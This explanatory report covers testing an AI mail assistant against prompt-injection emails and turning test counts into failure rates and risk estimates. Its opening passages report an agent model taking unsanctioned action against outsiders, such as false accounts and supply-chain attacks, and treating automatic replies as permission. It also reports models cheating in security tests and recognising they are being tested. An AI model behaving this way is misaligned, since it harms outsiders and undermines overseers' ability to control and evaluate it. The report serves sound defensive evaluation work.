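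The researchers told the scenario-writing model what kinds of situation were likely to produce the behaviour. This is sensible when looking for a rare failure, but it raises the rate, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in ordinary work. The figure is too low in another respect, because many runs ended while the agent was still struggling to create a false account, and some of them would probably have gone further with more time.

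Clearer instructions reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. In the ten scenarios that had most often triggered this behaviour in early tests, Astra took unsanctioned action against outsiders in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Any system owner can easily add the same sentence. But because the rate was still 8%, instructions alone cannot serve as the control, and the system also needs permissions that the agent cannot bypass.

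In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to carry on using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that no human had written the reply. The mail assistant's owner should check what happens when the assistant asks a question and nobody is there to answer. If the software sends a generic reply, the assistant may mistake it for permission.

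OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's statement that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. The two organisations used different tests, so both could be right about what they measured. An official who saw only one set of results would misjudge whether Astra is the safer model in every setting. Neither ranking can replace an agency's own tests of both models on the tasks it plans to give them.

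Less dramatic rule-breaking is also common. According to The Decoder, AISI found that five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in its cybersecurity tests by using shortcuts or actions that the rules prohibited. The mail assistant might similarly open twenty unrelated case files to guess where a vague email should go. Testers can look for this by giving it harmless but difficult messages and checking the database log for files it did not need to open.

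### Stale attack sets

A stored attack becomes less useful as a test once developers know about it. They may train their models on it or on similar attacks, so its success rate falls even if the models are no better at resisting new ones. Some of this training is a legitimate way to fix known weaknesses. OpenAI retests new models on jailbreaks from earlier periods to check that old weaknesses have not returned, but these retests cannot replace tests with new attacks, such as the rounds of automated attacks it also ran on Astra.

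Gray Swan keeps one of its benchmarks private to make it harder for developers to fit their models to it. It also repeats its competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a new model, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. An assessor can ask how old the newest attack in a test set is and whether the vendor had seen the set before the test. If the newest attack is older than the model, the developers could have trained the model on the whole set.

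### Judge errors

Somebody or something has to decide whether each attack worked, and for thousands of runs this is usually a language model. Let *p* be the true success rate, *m* the share of real successes that the judge misses, and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate is then

*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 attacks on the mail assistant succeed, and that the judge misses 10% of successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures. It will report about 9 real successes and 20 false ones, for a rate of 2.9%, nearly three times the truth. Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

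*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

The correction works only if the testers know *f* accurately. They would calculate a true rate of 2.1% if they believed *f* was 1%, and a negative rate if they believed it was 3%. When successes are rare, it is better for a person to read all 29 runs that the judge counted as successes, which takes an afternoon and removes the false successes. Missed successes are harder to find because they are among the other 971 runs, so the testers also need to read a random sample of those runs.

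Judges' errors can systematically favour the attacker. An automated search keeps whatever scores well, so it may learn to fool the judge instead of the system under test. Nasr and colleagues warn of this and therefore checked their successes by hand. Contest participants also have an incentive to fool the judge. In the 2025 competition, an automated judge made the first decision, and AISI's experts could review appeals. Participants seldom appeal decisions in their favour, so the appeals would have corrected missed successes more often than false ones.

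For the mail assistant, much of the judging needs no language model, because software can detect the unique strings in the invented case records.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that the situation is artificial. Souly and colleagues call this simulation awareness and consider it the main limitation of their results. When they reviewed Astra's written reasoning, they found that it sometimes described the outside maintainer as a real person and said that its actions could affect ordinary users. In other runs it correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation, such as a faulty CAPTCHA, but also claimed to find some that the researchers could not confirm.

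The effect could make the measured rate too low or too high. An agent that suspects a security test may be more careful than usual, which would lower the rate, but it may be less careful if it thinks nobody real can be hurt. Souly and colleagues believe this second effect may explain some of Astra's behaviour, though they still regard the behaviour as a concern.

It is difficult to hide a test from a capable agent. AISI put an agent running on OpenClaw in a closed environment on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still identified AISI by name, worked out who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Testers at the benefits agency can at least avoid obvious clues by using the assistant's normal account name and instructions, giving invented claimants plausible names and histories, and mixing the hostile emails into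 a day's worth of ordinary ones. If the model's reasoning is available, they can also compare the runs in which it mentions a test with the rest. This check is only partial, because a model may not write down everything that influences it.

### Scenarios unlike the deployment

The last source of error is the difference between test conditions and the conditions in which the system will work. Public benchmarks mostly give an agent one request from one user. The mail assistant instead works through a queue of messages from strangers, where a hostile email may be one of 5,000 that day and its instruction may take effect only later.

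A mismatch can make the task easier or harder for the attacker, and a single test may contain both kinds. AISI's test of the Astra models on a simulated company network had no security team to respond to the intrusion, and the testers had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI listed these differences in its report, as any test team should, because readers cannot work them out from a success rate.

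Some developers now support tests on complete products. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a three-week public contest in which people attack agents in the software that customers use. Such a contest is closer to what an authorising official needs, but it does not include the agency's own forwarding rules, permissions and case records. The agency has to test those on a full copy of its own system.

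A long run of failed attacks on such a copy would be encouraging, but it would show only that those particular attackers had failed. Willison (2026), a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, made this point about an AI assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts. He would still not deploy a system in which a successful injection could cause irreversible damage. Disclosing a claimant's health record would be irreversible.

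## From test counts to a failure rate

Suppose the agency tests the mail assistant on a full copy of its system. The testers write 50 attack scenarios, each with one hostile email and a set of invented case files for it to target. They run each scenario 12 times because the model's output varies, which makes 600 runs. The failure event occurs in 18 of these runs, when case data reaches one of the outside mailboxes that the testers set up. All 18 failures come from six scenarios, each of which causes a failure in 3 of its 12 runs. The other 44 scenarios never cause one.

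The attack success rate is 18/600, or 3%. If the test report gives only this figure, the official will not know how far the true rate may be from 3%, or how likely an attacker who keeps trying is to succeed. Both depend on how the successes are spread across the scenarios.

### The margin of error

Testers usually express the margin of error as a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. If the 600 runs were independent, they could use the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions:

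[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p̂* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p̂* = 0.03 and *n* = 600, the interval runs from about 1.9% to 4.7%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this formula for small tests because the more common one, *p̂* ± 1.96 standard errors, gives intervals that are too narrow. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the common formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

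However, the 600 runs are not independent. Six scenarios work a quarter of the time and the rest apparently never do, so twelve runs of one scenario are less informative than single runs of twelve different scenarios. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question for this reason, and recommends averaging the results for each question and treating the averages as the sample. The agency then has 50 data points, six at 0.25 and 44 at 0. Their variance is

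*s*² = [6 × (0.25 − 0.03)² + 44 × (0 − 0.03)²] / 49 ≈ 0.00673

The standard error is √(*s*²/50), or about 1.16 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval of about 0.7% to 5.3%.

If the runs had been independent, the standard error would have been 0.70 points. The 600 runs therefore give only about as much information as 216 independent ones. Miller found a larger difference on a reading-comprehension benchmark with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates intervals that allow for repeated runs of the same item.

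Even the wider interval's upper limit may be too low. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's type of correction also understates the uncertainty in small tests, and here all the successful attacks come from six scenarios. Applying the Wilson formula to the scenarios alone gives a rough check. Six weak scenarios out of 50 are consistent with a true share of 5.6% to 23.8%. If attacks succeed 25% of the time in weak scenarios, the overall success rate is between 1.4% and 6.0%. This range is also approximate, because it ignores the uncertainty in the 25%, but a cautious agency would use 6% as the upper limit in its robustness claim.

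### More scenarios or more runs

Miller also shows how to divide a testing budget. The variance of the estimated rate is

(*V* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where *n* is now the number of scenarios, *K* is the number of runs of each, *V* is the variance of the true success rates between scenarios, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same scenario. More runs reduce only the second term. For the mail assistant, *V* is about 0.0047 and *W* about 0.0245, which gives these standard errors:

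| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 600 | 1.16 |
| 50 | 120 | 6,000 | 0.99 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 0.80 |
| 600 | 1 | 600 | 0.70 |

Spreading the original 600 runs over 200 scenarios would help more than running the same 50 scenarios ten times as often. But a good scenario takes a skilled person some time to write, while an extra run needs only computing time.

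Repeated runs also show which scenarios succeed often, which the standard error does not. With one run of each scenario, the testers would see about 18 successes and could not tell whether every scenario worked 3% of the time or a few worked often. Princeton University's comment to NIST recommends reporting the variation between runs of each task for this reason. At the benefits agency, engineers could look for a feature that the six weak scenarios share, such as text hidden in an attachment, and fix it. They would then need new scenarios for the next test, because a fix may work only on the emails that prompted it.

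### The scenarios nobody wrote

The test could measure either how often these 50 scenarios succeed or how often scenarios of this kind succeed. This distinction is the basis of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide that NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. The guide defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on a fixed set of questions and *generalised accuracy* as performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

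If the agency cares only about its 50 scenarios, the uncertainty comes from variation between runs in the six weak ones. The standard error is √(6 × 0.25 × 0.75/12)/50, or 0.61 points, and the interval is about 1.8% to 4.2%. If the agency also cares about similar scenarios, the choice of 50 adds uncertainty, and the interval is the earlier 0.7% to 5.3%. The interval that treats all 600 runs as independent is wrong in both cases. An authorising official nearly always needs the 0.7% to 5.3% interval, because real attackers will not restrict themselves to the testers' emails.

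Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalised linear mixed model*, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing. In its simplest form, the model assumes that

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b*

where *p* is the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly, *a* is the system's ability, and *b* is how easy the question is. The values of *b* vary from question to question and usually follow a bell curve. Fitting all the results together gives estimates of each system's ability, each question's difficulty and the spread of difficulties.

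The researchers tried the method on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. Its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, adds that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. If an agency chose between such models by their benchmark scores, its choice might depend on which questions happened to be in the set.

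The method also separates variation between questions from variation between runs. A group of models averaged about 83% on both word problems about simple tables and exercises in formal logic, but their results on the table problems were more consistent on each question and differed more between questions. On one benchmark, the difficulty labels that the question-writers had assigned were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Testers should probably be equally wary of their own guesses about which attacks are strongest.

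None of the three benchmarks measured attacks, and the narrower intervals depend on the model's assumptions. A bell curve fits the mail assistant's results poorly, because six scenarios succeed a quarter of the time and 44 never do. The method gives testers some ways to check its assumptions, and an assessor should ask whether they used them.

### What 3% means after ten attempts

An attacker who can send ten emails has a greater than 3% chance of obtaining case data, and the exact chance depends on how the attacker chooses the emails.

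If the attacker picks one of the 50 scenarios at random for each email, every attempt has a 3% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%.

If the attacker instead picks one scenario at random and sends it ten times, there is a 6 in 50 chance that it is a weak one. All ten attempts with a weak scenario fail with probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so at least one succeeds with probability 94.4%. The attacker's overall chance of success is 0.12 × 0.944, or 11%. For an attacker who already knows a weak scenario, the chance is 94%.

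| How the attacker chooses | After 1 attempt | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a scenario at random each time | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| Repeats one scenario picked at random | 3% | 11% | 12% |
| Repeats a scenario known to be weak | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |

The test results are the same in every row. An official who saw only "3%" could not tell which row applied, and neither could the testers unless they knew what attackers can find out. Someone who copies an attack from the internet and keeps resending it is in the middle row, while someone who can practise on another copy of the vendor's model is closer to the last row. An attacker with no inside knowledge can also send all 50 emails once. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.75⁶, or 82%, and a success shows the attacker which email is worth repeating.

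These figures are uncertain. Three successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 53%, so the chance that at least one of ten attempts with a weak scenario succeeds could be anywhere from about 61% to nearly 100%. Twelve clean runs don't prove that a scenario is harmless either. A scenario with a true success rate of 22% would still fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. The test report should therefore give the result for every scenario, and the official should ask for the chance of at least one success within the number of attempts that the agency's limits allow.

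### How many clean runs a low rate requires

Suppose engineers repair the assistant and the next test produces no successes. The common formula from the start of this section would now give 0% with no margin of error at all, a flaw that Bowyer and colleagues point out. The testers can calculate a proper upper limit by asking how likely a clean test would be if the true rate were *p*. The chance of no successes in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To claim at 95% confidence that the rate is below *p*, the testers need this chance to be at most 5%:

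(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.001, this is 2.9957/0.0010005, which rounds up to 2,995 runs. For small rates, *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

At one minute per run, 2,995 runs take about two days and 3 million take nearly six years, although testers can run many copies at once. Testers who decided in advance to allow one success would need about 4,740 runs to support the 1-in-1,000 claim. If they repair the fault, they have to restart the count, because the earlier runs tested a different version of the system.

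Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% describes how demanding the test was. A system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. The 95% is not the probability that this system's rate is below the limit, which also depends on how likely that was before the test.

Clean runs count in full only if they are independent. If the testers ran their 50 scenarios 60 times each with no successful attacks, they would have 3,000 clean runs but only 50 clean scenarios. They could then conclude, at 95% confidence, that fewer than about 5.8% of similar scenarios are weak, since 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. More runs of the same emails would not lower that limit. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 scenarios are weak, the agency would need nearly 3,000 different clean scenarios, and minor rewordings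 of one idea would not count as different.

All these sums also assume that future inputs resemble the test. Reliability engineers call the expected mix of inputs the *operational profile*. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use it to define the failure rate of a classifier:

*λ* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *Op*(*x*) d*x*

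*I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets input *x* wrong and 0 otherwise, and *Op*(*x*) is the probability density of *x* in use. Their method estimates the profile from collected data, measures how often the classifier errs on inputs close to each data point, and combines the two. For the payslip classifier, this would give common kinds of payslip more weight than rare ones.

A change in the profile changes *λ*, as with the speech recogniser. In the mail assistant's test, 12% of the scenarios were of the weak kind and the failure rate was 3%. If 24% of real hostile emails are of that kind, the rate is 6%, and if all are, it is 25%. For ordinary mail, the agency can check the profile by comparing the test emails with last month's mail. But attackers will favour the weak kind, so random sampling from the expected inputs is not enough to measure the risk from attackers, as *Functional trustworthiness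 of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023) warns.

### Estimating rates too small to observe

An agency that cannot run millions of tests may still want to estimate a very low failure rate. If the model's developer cooperates, the testers can use *importance sampling*, in which they deliberately make the failure more common and then correct the estimate to account for this.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered the internal signals of five openly available language models so that they gave harmful answers more often. They sampled *k* answers from an altered model and estimated the original's failure rate for the same question as

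(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) × *P*(*xᵢ*)/*Q*(*xᵢ*)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, *P* is the original model's probability of giving answer *xᵢ*, and *Q* is the altered model's probability. A harmful answer that the altered model gives 100 times as often as the original therefore counts as one hundredth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition.

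They also asked the unaltered models 313 harmful questions 10,000 times each. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions when it answered each once with the randomness off, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them over 10,000 tries. A language model judged the answers, and the 74% figure is very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, that alone would produce at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the questions.

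Importance sampling needs the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs and a way to alter its internal signals, so an agency that rents the mail assistant's model would have to ask the vendor to run it. The experiments tested single answers, not agents that take many steps with tools. Each estimate also applies only to one exact input. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the failure rate by several orders of magnitude, so a low rate for one hostile email is poor evidence of the rate for the next one.

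Another approach uses a sample of inputs to estimate the worst case in a larger set. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first measure each input's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour in one run. They take the ten inputs with the highest probabilities and convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of inputs. They therefore fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to estimate the highest scores in the larger set.

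Suppose the agency tests 1,000 hostile emails. The most effective works 1% of the time and the tenth most effective 0.1%. For simplicity, the line can be drawn through these two points alone. The tenth most effective of 1,000 emails represents the expected best of 100, so −ln *p* for the best email falls by one third, from 6.91 to 4.61, when the number of emails rises from 100 to 1,000. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase, the best of 10,000 emails would work about 4.6% of the time and the best of 100,000 about 13%, whereas an agency that looked only at the sample would have put the worst case at 1%.

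Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 13% would be consistent with anything from 1.3% to 100%. About a third of their worst-case forecasts were too low. The forecast depends heavily on which ten inputs happen to rank highest in the sample, and the sample may be too small to show how the extremes behave.

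Measuring a rate of 0.1% for each of 1,000 emails could also take millions of runs. Jones and colleagues avoided this in most of their experiments by reading the probability the model assigned to one particular output, but a disclosure by the mail assistant can take many forms and involve several steps. To reduce the number of runs, they suggest stopping early on inputs that are unlikely to be among the worst, or using importance sampling.

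The forecast assumes that the test inputs and later inputs come from the same source, and that the people writing them do not adapt to the model. The agency could use it to estimate how often the assistant will misdirect ordinary mail over a year. It could also apply to attackers who send large numbers of emails from the same automatic generator that the testers used. An adaptive attacker writes emails that the generator would not have produced, so the forecast does not cover them. Extrapolating from the results of stored attacks would not have predicted how often the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues succeeded.

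### Claims that use evidence from before the test

The formula for clean runs does not use anything the agency knew before the test. If engineers have already checked the permissions software line by line, it seems wasteful to test the system as if nobody had looked at it. *Bayesian* methods combine the earlier evidence with the test results. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it using the results.

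When a test has few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior. Few assessors could justify an exact probability for every possible failure rate, and using a convenient curve supplied by software adds assumptions that nobody has defended. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, an existing method that Zhao and colleagues extended to cover tests with a few failures, requires only a partial belief from the assessor, such as "I am 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least confidence in the system.

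If *θ* is the prior confidence that the rate is at most *ε*, and *n* runs are clean, the lowest possible confidence that the rate is at most a larger limit *p* is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In this worst case, the system is one of two kinds. Either it just meets the target *ε*, or it only just exceeds the limit *p* and so is as hard as possible to catch. Each clean run favours the better kind slightly. With *ε* at 1 in 10,000 and *p* at 1 in 1,000, the number of clean runs needed to reach 95% is:

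| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Strong earlier evidence can therefore make most of the testing unnecessary. Weak evidence requires more runs than the 2,995 in the previous calculation. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the 95% here is the probability that the claim is true, given the assessor's stated belief.

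A single failure can sharply reduce the confidence this method guarantees. Suppose the attacker had succeeded in one of the 1,731 runs, and the assessor believed that no such system could have a failure rate below 1 in a million. The guaranteed confidence would fall from 95% to about 2%. The worst-case prior is now one in which a good system almost never fails, so a single failure is strong evidence that this system is not good. An assessor who thinks 2% is too pessimistic has to justify a more detailed prior.

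Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, suggest basing the prior confidence on evidence of how developers built, trained and verified a network, including formal proofs of robustness. No such proofs exist for the mail assistant's language model, and a claim of 80% confidence in it would be little more than a guess. Prior confidence is easier to justify for ordinary software around the model. Engineers can thoroughly examine a short program that blocks every recipient who is not on an approved list, and the agency may have records of how similar programs performed. In their study of autonomous vehicles, Zhao, Salako and colleagues also draw prior confidence from simple safety subsystems.

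The published results mostly assume independent trials, an unchanged system and a constant operational profile. Researchers have since relaxed the first assumption. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the conservative approach to tests whose results may be related, as the 12 runs of one scenario are. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does similar work. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the lowest probability that software will run without failure in future. An official may find that more useful than a rate, for example when judging how likely the assistant is to get through the next 1,000 hostile emails without a disclosure.

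An adaptive attacker violates the assumption of a constant profile. A conservative prior gives no protection if the attacks change after the test. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, argues more generally that no finite test can rule out an adversary who stays inactive until the system has passed. It is therefore safest to read a failure rate from any of these methods as applying only to the kinds of attack the testers used and the version they tested.

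### Sampling attackers instead of emails

The agency can get closer to the claim it needs by treating each attacker, rather than each email, as a trial. It could hire ten teams, give each the knowledge and number of attempts stated in the robustness claim, and record only whether the team causes the failure event before using up its attempts. The teams can adapt freely, because all of a team's attempts count as one trial.

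If all ten teams fail, the agency can say at 95% confidence that fewer than about 26% of comparable teams would succeed, since 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. To lower that limit to 5%, 59 teams would all have to fail. The teams must also work separately, because ten teams that share notes are closer to one large team.

These limits are much weaker than 1 in 1,000, but they apply to attackers who learn from their failures. They still hold only if the hired teams are at least as capable and well equipped as the real attackers, which is hard to judge for a system that anybody can email. Counting by attacker also suits the risk calculation that follows, which starts from the number of attackers the agency expects in a year.

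## Turning failure rates into risk

The mail assistant's test produced a failure rate, but the official has to accept or refuse a risk. That risk also depends on how many attacks the agency receives, what other safeguards an attack has to get past, and how much harm a disclosure does. PRA combines the failure rate with these factors to estimate the risk. It works well for pumps and valves, but needs more care when an attacker is choosing how to make the system fail.

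### Where the method comes from

The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was the first large PRA of commercial nuclear power stations. Serious reactor accidents were too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them, so the team broke each possible accident into steps, such as a burst pipe followed by a pump that fails to start. The team then used records of how often pipes and pumps failed to estimate that a core meltdown would occur about once in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. A review panel endorsed the general method in 1978 but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

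Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave PRA its usual definition of risk in *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). The assessor answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The risk is the full list of answers, one set for each scenario. Multiplying likelihood by consequence gives an average loss, but Kaplan and Garrick warned against treating that average as the risk, because a frequent small loss and a rare catastrophe can have the same average.

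PRA has two main tools. An *event tree* runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether it works. A *fault tree* runs backwards from a failure to the smaller failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all must occur.

### The mail assistant's event tree

For the mail assistant, the initiating event is an email arriving with hidden instructions to send case data outside the agency. Suppose the agency expects 200 of these emails a year, each from a different attacker. An inbound filter misses 30% of them. The model follows the instructions in 3% of the emails it reads, which is the rate from the earlier test counts. Software then checks outgoing messages and misses 10% of attempted disclosures. All the figures are invented.

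| Outcome | Calculation | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops the email | 200 × 0.7 | 140 |
| The email gets through, but the model ignores the instructions | 200 × 0.3 × 0.97 | 58.2 |
| The model obeys, but the outbound check stops the data | 200 × 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Case data leaves the agency | 200 × 0.3 × 0.03 × 0.1 | 0.18 |

The tree gives 0.18 disclosures a year, or about one every five and a half years. If disclosures occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^−0.18, or 16.5%.

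This calculation is valid only if the testers measured the 3% on the model alone, with the filter and the outbound check switched off. If both were on, the 3% is already the failure rate of the whole system, and multiplying it by 0.3 and 0.1 counts the safeguards twice. An assessor should check this first, because the mistake understates the risk by a factor of about 33.

The 10% for the outbound check could come from a fault tree. Suppose the check fails if it is offline (1% of the time), if the data is in an encoding it cannot read (4% of attempts), or if staff have approved the destination by mistake (5%). Any one of these causes is enough to make the check fail, so an OR gate joins them. If the causes are independent, the check fails with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 10%.

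The estimate also needs a range. The earlier test's 95% interval for the model's rate, 0.7% to 5.3%, gives about 0.04 to 0.32 disclosures a year if the other figures are held fixed. Those figures are uncertain too, so analysts usually use *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the tree's result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the 95% ranges are 100 to 400 attacks a year, 20% to 45% for the filter and 5% to 20% for the outbound check. If every input follows a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that multiply together, the result is roughly 0.03 to 0.5 disclosures a year.

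### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates together assumes that they fail independently. Nuclear engineers learnt to distrust that assumption because of *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several safeguards at once. Two backup pumps that each fail to start once in 1,000 attempts would both fail only once in a million attempts if they were independent. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same maintenance error, both will fail about once in 10,000 attempts, which is about a hundred times as often.

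Software components can also fail from a shared cause. In *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024) at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear energy, assess this risk in the digital control systems of power stations. They group components that share an input, a functional requirement or a design, and assign each group a probability that its components will fail together. The mail assistant's filter and model share an input because both read the same email. They may also share a design if the filter is itself a language model.

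In the earlier test, 12% of the attack scenarios worked a quarter of the time and the rest never worked. Suppose that whatever makes those emails effective, such as text hidden in an attachment, also helps them past the filter. Say it misses 90% of them and about 22% of the others, which keeps its overall miss rate at 30%. Of 200 attacks, 24 are effective. About 21.6 of these get past the filter, the model obeys 5.4, and the outbound check misses 0.54. That is three times the original estimate, although the averages in the tree are all unchanged.

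Then the attackers adapt. Once they learn which emails work, they stop sending the others, so the filter misses 90% of all attacks and the model obeys 25% of those it reads:

200 × 0.9 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 4.5 disclosures a year

The chance of at least one failure in a year is now almost 99%, even though there are no more attackers than before and the system has not changed.

The first tree went wrong by multiplying average miss rates as if the safeguards, and the attacker's choice of email, had nothing to do with one another. The correct calculation is

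*P*(disclosure) = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*M* | *F*) × *P*(*O* | *F*, *M*)

where *F*, *M* and *O* are failures of the filter, the model and the outbound check, and the bar means "given that". The second term is the rate at which the model obeys emails that have already beaten the filter, and all three terms must refer to the same attackers. Separate teams that test the filter and the model with separate sets of emails cannot supply these numbers.

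The simulated range did not show this either, because it covered only the mix of attacks in the test. Even with every input at the top of its range, the first tree gives 400 × 0.45 × 0.053 × 0.2, or 1.9 disclosures a year, less than half of 4.5.

The two trees make different predictions that staff can check. The first predicts fewer than two attempted disclosures a year that only the outbound check stops, and the second predicts about 40. A few months of logs from that check would help show which tree is more accurate.

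### Estimating the numbers that tests cannot supply

Tests can measure how often the safeguards fail, but not how many attacks will occur or what a disclosure will cost. Many companies estimate these with Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that expresses cyber risk in money. FAIR divides risk into how often a loss occurs and how large it is. Loss frequency is the number of attacks multiplied by the share that succeed. Loss size includes direct costs, such as investigating the incident, and the costs of other people's reactions, such as lawsuits and fines. The analyst enters a range for each input, and a simulation produces a range of yearly losses.

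Suppose that 95% of disclosures expose one claimant and cost $50,000, while 5% expose thousands and cost $2 million. The average cost is $147,500 per disclosure. At 0.18 disclosures a year, the expected loss is about $27,000 a year, and the chance of at least one $2 million loss is 0.9% a year. With adaptive attackers, the expected loss rises to about $664,000 a year and the chance of at least one $2 million loss to about 20%. An official should ask for the chance of a large loss as well as the average, for the reason Kaplan and Garrick gave.

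FAIR specifies how to combine the inputs but cannot make them accurate. The agency can compare its estimates with its own incident records, though these will contain few attacks on AI systems. Money is also a poor measure of the harm to a claimant when a stranger reads her medical history.

#### Asking experts

When there are no records, analysts turn to *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting judgements as numbers. An expert might say that the agency will receive at least 50 attacks a year, most likely 150, and at most 550. A common formula for the mean of such a range is

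(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

which gives 200. The mean is higher than the expert's best guess because the range extends much further upwards than downwards. An analyst who simply entered the best guess of 150 would understate the risk by a quarter.

The most detailed public example for AI is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It estimates how much AI helps criminals and states carry out nine kinds of cyberattack, including phishing, ransomware and sabotage of infrastructure, using a general method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). AI is the attacker's tool here, not the target, but the calculation has the same form as the mail assistant's. It multiplies the number of attackers by the number of attacks each makes in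 a year, the chance of success and the damage.

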